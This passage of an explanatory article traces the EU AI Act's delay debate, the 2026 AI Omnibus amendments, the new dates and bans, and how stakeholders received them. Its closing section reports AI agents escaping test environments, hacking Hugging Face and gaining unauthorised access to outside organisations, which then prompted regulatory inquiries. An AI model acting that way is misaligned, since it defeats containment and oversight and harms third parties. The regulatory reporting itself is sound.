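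The strength of the arguments depended largely on how the pause was designed. CCIA Europe's proposed pause had no end date, so companies could not have planned product launches around it. The two-year pause the chief executives proposed would have been easier to plan for, but the EU would have been simplifying the rules in the meantime, and companies would not have known which version to prepare for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support tools were in place, with fixed dates as a backstop, so companies would have known the latest possible start date but not the actual one.

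Hacker and colleagues spoke to companies in September and October 2025, while the question of a delay was still open. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the health software company Tiplu, did not know which preparations were already necessary and which the company should postpone. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, said her company had begun its risk analyses early: "when the regulation comes, we'll be prepared." A pause would have relieved Tiplu but also reduced the value of Empion's head start.

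The TIC Council, which opposed a pause in *Let the Clock Run*, had a commercial motive, but so did any manufacturer that wanted to postpone the cost of compliance. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's "clear definitions" provide the legal certainty and consumer trust that small firms need. This supports the law, but not necessarily its dates. Business opinion therefore varied with what a company sold and how far it had prepared, and the chief executives could not speak for all businesses.

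### Did talk of a delay hold up national authorities?

Parliament and the Council have since confirmed one half of the "vicious cycle" that the September signatories described, namely that the missing authorities strengthened the case for a delay. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they wrote that delayed standards and the "delayed establishment of the governance and the conformity assessment frameworks at national ..." had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected" (recital 2). Member states' governments, which sit in the Council, thus cited their own lateness as one reason for the amendment.

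There is less evidence that talk of a delay made governments late in the first place. By the time Poland's stop-the-clock paper reached the Council, two months before the deadline for designating authorities, a government on schedule should already have had its legislation well advanced. The debate could have slowed governments that were already behind after that, especially while Virkkunen left open the possibility of postponing the high-risk rules.

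Zerhusen told Hacker and colleagues that Germany and many other member states had neither defined their supervisory structures in law nor set them up, and that some countries were planning several separate offices. The lack of regulators was a weaker reason for delay than the lack of standards, because a company can prepare its documentation without a regulator, and governments could have solved the problem by setting up the regulators as the Act already required.

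Systems that need an outside assessor's certificate are an exception, because the assessors depend on the missing authorities for approval. Parliament and the Council partly remedied this without moving the start date. According to recital 18, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, assessors already approved under certain product safety laws may also check high-risk AI systems under some conditions.

### What evidence did the Commission have?

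The Commission did not carry out the impact assessment that the July signatories had demanded, arguing that the changes were too targeted and technical to need one. It instead published a staff working document, an analysis by its own officials, alongside the proposals of 19 November. It estimated that the digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI Act, and it leaves out the harms of a delay, such as the harm to job applicants if a biased hiring tool escapes the high-risk rules for another sixteen months.

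Later that month the Ombudsman strengthened the signatories' complaint about procedure. In case 983/2025/MAS, the inquiry into the sustainability omnibus that they had cited in July, Anjinho found maladministration. The Commission had cited urgency to depart from its own rules on preparing legislation, but had not properly justified that urgency. She found the same in two other proposals, on farm policy and migrant smuggling. Her findings do not cover the AI Omnibus, for which the Commission had at least issued a call for evidence, but that proposal also went ahead without a full impact assessment.

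For a study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants, chosen to cover a range of sectors, company sizes and civil society organisations. A sample like this can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. The German AI Association, which had signed the chief executives' letter, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its network. Most of the people they spoke to nevertheless supported the Act's aims.

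More time would have helped with some difficulties that companies described, such as late guidance and staff shortages, but not with duplication. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German risk management rules for banks at about 90%. SAP expected to report the same incident under several EU laws. BMW pointed out that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance noted that testing for discrimination can require sensitive personal data that the GDPR restricts.

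Clearer guidance might settle some of these conflicts, but others would require changes to the law. The civil society groups had reason to fear that a limited reopening would grow into a broad one. But they rejected even targeted changes, which left companies with no remedy for duplication that the legislation had created. Hacker and colleagues recommended removing duplicate requirements and adjusting the enforcement deadlines in the short term. They used "simplification" to mean clearer rules with fewer overlaps, and they opposed any weakening of the Act's safeguards.

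## What did the EU decide, and how does it compare with what each side asked?

The EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, and did not change the dates for GPAI models. The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and GPAI models. The civil society groups had wanted to keep the Act's original dates and text, but the law that moved the high-risk dates also changed what the Act requires.

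### How the refusal became a delay

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, revived the idea of a pause on 16 September 2025. In a speech in Brussels, published in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice had helped to clarify responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Kroet and Genovese (2025), in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, mention his call alongside the chief executives' letter, but he asked for less than they did because he left out GPAI models. His reason was also vaguer than Poland's. Poland's pause would end when the standards arrived, but it is hard to say when anyone will understand the drawbacks of rules that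 have not started.

Six days later, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That left open a partial one, which the Commission proposed on 19 November as part of the AI Omnibus.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start after it confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, according to the draft text reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The Annex III rules would start six months after that decision and the Annex I rules twelve months after it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. For example, if the Commission had confirmed this in January 2027, the Annex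 III rules would have started that July. If the decision came late or never, the rules would start on backstop dates, which CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Lawyers at William Fry complained that nobody knew when the Commission would make such a decision. Parliament and the Council removed the mechanism. The Council agreed on 13 March 2026 to a position favouring fixed deadlines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives Parliament's reason as "predictability and legal certainty".

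The European Parliament and the Council chose the Commission's backstop dates, so companies got certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed. The public lost the chance of an earlier start, though one was unlikely because the standards were so late. The rules will start on the fixed dates whether or not the standards are finished. In recital 40 of the new law, Parliament and the Council told the Commission to have the support measures in place "in due time", partly to avoid further delays.

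Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Only 12 more members voted against it than in March, but abstentions rose more than sevenfold. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, lawmakers had given this part of the digital package "utmost priority" because of that deadline.

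| Rules | Original start | Start under the chief executives' letter | Start adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Not clearly specified | 2 August 2028 |

A timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service updated on 21 October 2026 lists the same adopted dates.

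Lawmakers also briefly delayed the requirement to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had proposed February 2027 and Parliament had wanted November 2026.

### What the delay means for a CV-screening tool

Once the Annex III rules start, the provider of a CV-screening tool must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy requirements. Job applicants will now wait until December 2027 for those protections instead of August 2026.

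The wait could be much longer for some tools, because Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption was in the original Act, but its cut-off has moved with the start date.

The delay makes a difference only for tools first sold between the original and new deadlines. Under the original dates, the provider of a tool first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Under the new ones, it can sell the tool without meeting them, and can continue to do so after December 2027. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council explained that the relevant date is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale. The provider could therefore sell the same tool to new customers in 2029 without ever having met the requirements.

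The exemption has limits. If a tool is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans, so emotion recognition in workplaces stays illegal even in older software, and the GDPR still applies to applicants' data. A significant redesign also ends the exemption. Providers update software often, and replacing a tool's underlying AI model might well count as a significant redesign. But the rule gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and keep later changes small.

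### What happened to the civil society demands

The coalition's demand for no delay succeeded only for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and its demand not to reopen the Act failed. Among other changes, Parliament and the Council softened the duty to ensure AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Some concessions for small firms now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

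Lawmakers also let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new text also allows it for companies that use those systems, and for other AI systems and models, where it is "strictly necessary" and under the same safeguards. This addresses a conflict with the GDPR that small technology companies had complained about. The change could help someone who tests a CV tool for discrimination, but more companies will handle sensitive data.

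The coalition never got the impact assessment it had demanded in July 2025, and the Advisory Forum still did not exist in April 2026.

Providers that exempt a system from the high-risk rules must still register it publicly, although the Commission had proposed to drop this duty. Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* notes that the Council wanted to reinstate it. Parliament agreed. However, providers no longer have to summarise in the register why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. A rejected job applicant could still find out that a CV tool exists and that its provider has exempted it, but not the provider's reasoning. The provider must still write that reasoning down before selling the tool, and national authorities can ask to see it.

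The law also changes how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get information. They must now request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The rights authorities can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it. An equality body investigating a hiring tool will therefore depend more on the national authorities whose absence the coalition criticised in September 2025.

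Some of the changes moved toward what civil society groups wanted. The AI Office will supervise many AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same company or corporate group, which makes enforcement less dependent on national governments. The office can impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. In recital 29, lawmakers also called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, but named no figure. The June 2025 letter's signatories had asked for 200.

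### Machinery and the new bans

Parliament and the Council made two changes that neither the chief executives nor the coalition had specifically requested in 2025. One takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must instead write safety requirements matching the Act's into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will follow one set of rules instead of two. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for AI that sets the pace of work, allocates tasks or monitors workers. Carrying over the Act's requirements should reduce that gap, but how much depends on what the Commission writes.

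Parliament had wanted to go further and loosen the Act's duties for medical devices, toys and other products that have their own safety laws. Those products remain under the Act, but a new clause requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where their own laws already give equal or better protection, so that duplicate duties can be dropped. Overall protection must not decrease.

The other change is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system made for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if it has not taken reasonable precautions and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without major technical changes. A general image generator with adequate safeguards is therefore legal. Offenders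 face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. EDRi accepted that the harm was severe but thought the ban did not belong in a law presented as technical simplification, since the Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of bans. The July 2025 signatories had warned that reopening the Act might lead to amendments that went far beyond the original purpose. The ban was such an amendment, but it strengthened the Act's protections.

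### How each side received the law

In spring 2026, shortly before the final negotiations, EDRi and 39 other organisations sent an open letter, *Safeguard the AI Act*, to members of Parliament, the Cypriot presidency of the Council and the member states. They welcomed the return of the registration duty but wanted all the original information restored. They also opposed Parliament's plans for medical AI and the new limits on fundamental rights bodies, and asked the institutions to reject the omnibus altogether. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International signed, but BEUC, which had helped draft the July 2025 letter, did not.

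After the deal of 7 May, EDRi again called for its rejection. It warned that if the EU reopens digital laws before they apply, companies will treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". That is a serious objection, because lawmakers changed the AI Act's main high-risk rules before they had ever applied. But if the deal had been rejected, those rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 without any harmonised standards for companies to rely on. EDRi wanted guidance, resources and timely work on standards instead of a delay, but by May it was too late for these measures to help companies before August.

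BEUC's response was more mixed when the Council adopted the law. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), the consumer group criticised the delay and the exclusion of machinery but called the new ban "welcome, albeit long overdue". It also noted that the stricter rules for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance remain, though they will start later.

The Commission had defended its proposal as a targeted simplification of how the Act is implemented. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council similarly described the new measures as help with compliance "without reducing the level of protection". Most of the requirements for Annex III systems do keep the same level of protection, but people who deal with an exempt CV tool during the delay are less protected. In Parliament's announcement of the vote, its two lead negotiators described the law rather differently. Arba Kokalari,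 a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, emphasised that the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, thought the relief was too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly bought itself time. Her criticism fits the Annex III rules, which companies will have to follow in much the same form from December 2027, but it fits machinery less well because manufacturers there got a different set of rules.

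### How the Commission has used the GPAI rules

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the GPAI duties on 2 August 2026, as planned, and soon faced a difficult case. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. She did not name them, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Its questions cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including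 whether models run in environments they cannot escape. External evaluation was also a main concern in the June 2025 letter.

The timetable the chief executives requested would have delayed the GPAI duties until August 2027, so the AI Office would have had none to enforce when the incidents happened.

It is also not yet clear whether the existing duties cover them. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this excludes testing before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company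 up to 3% of its yearly sales for a breach. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
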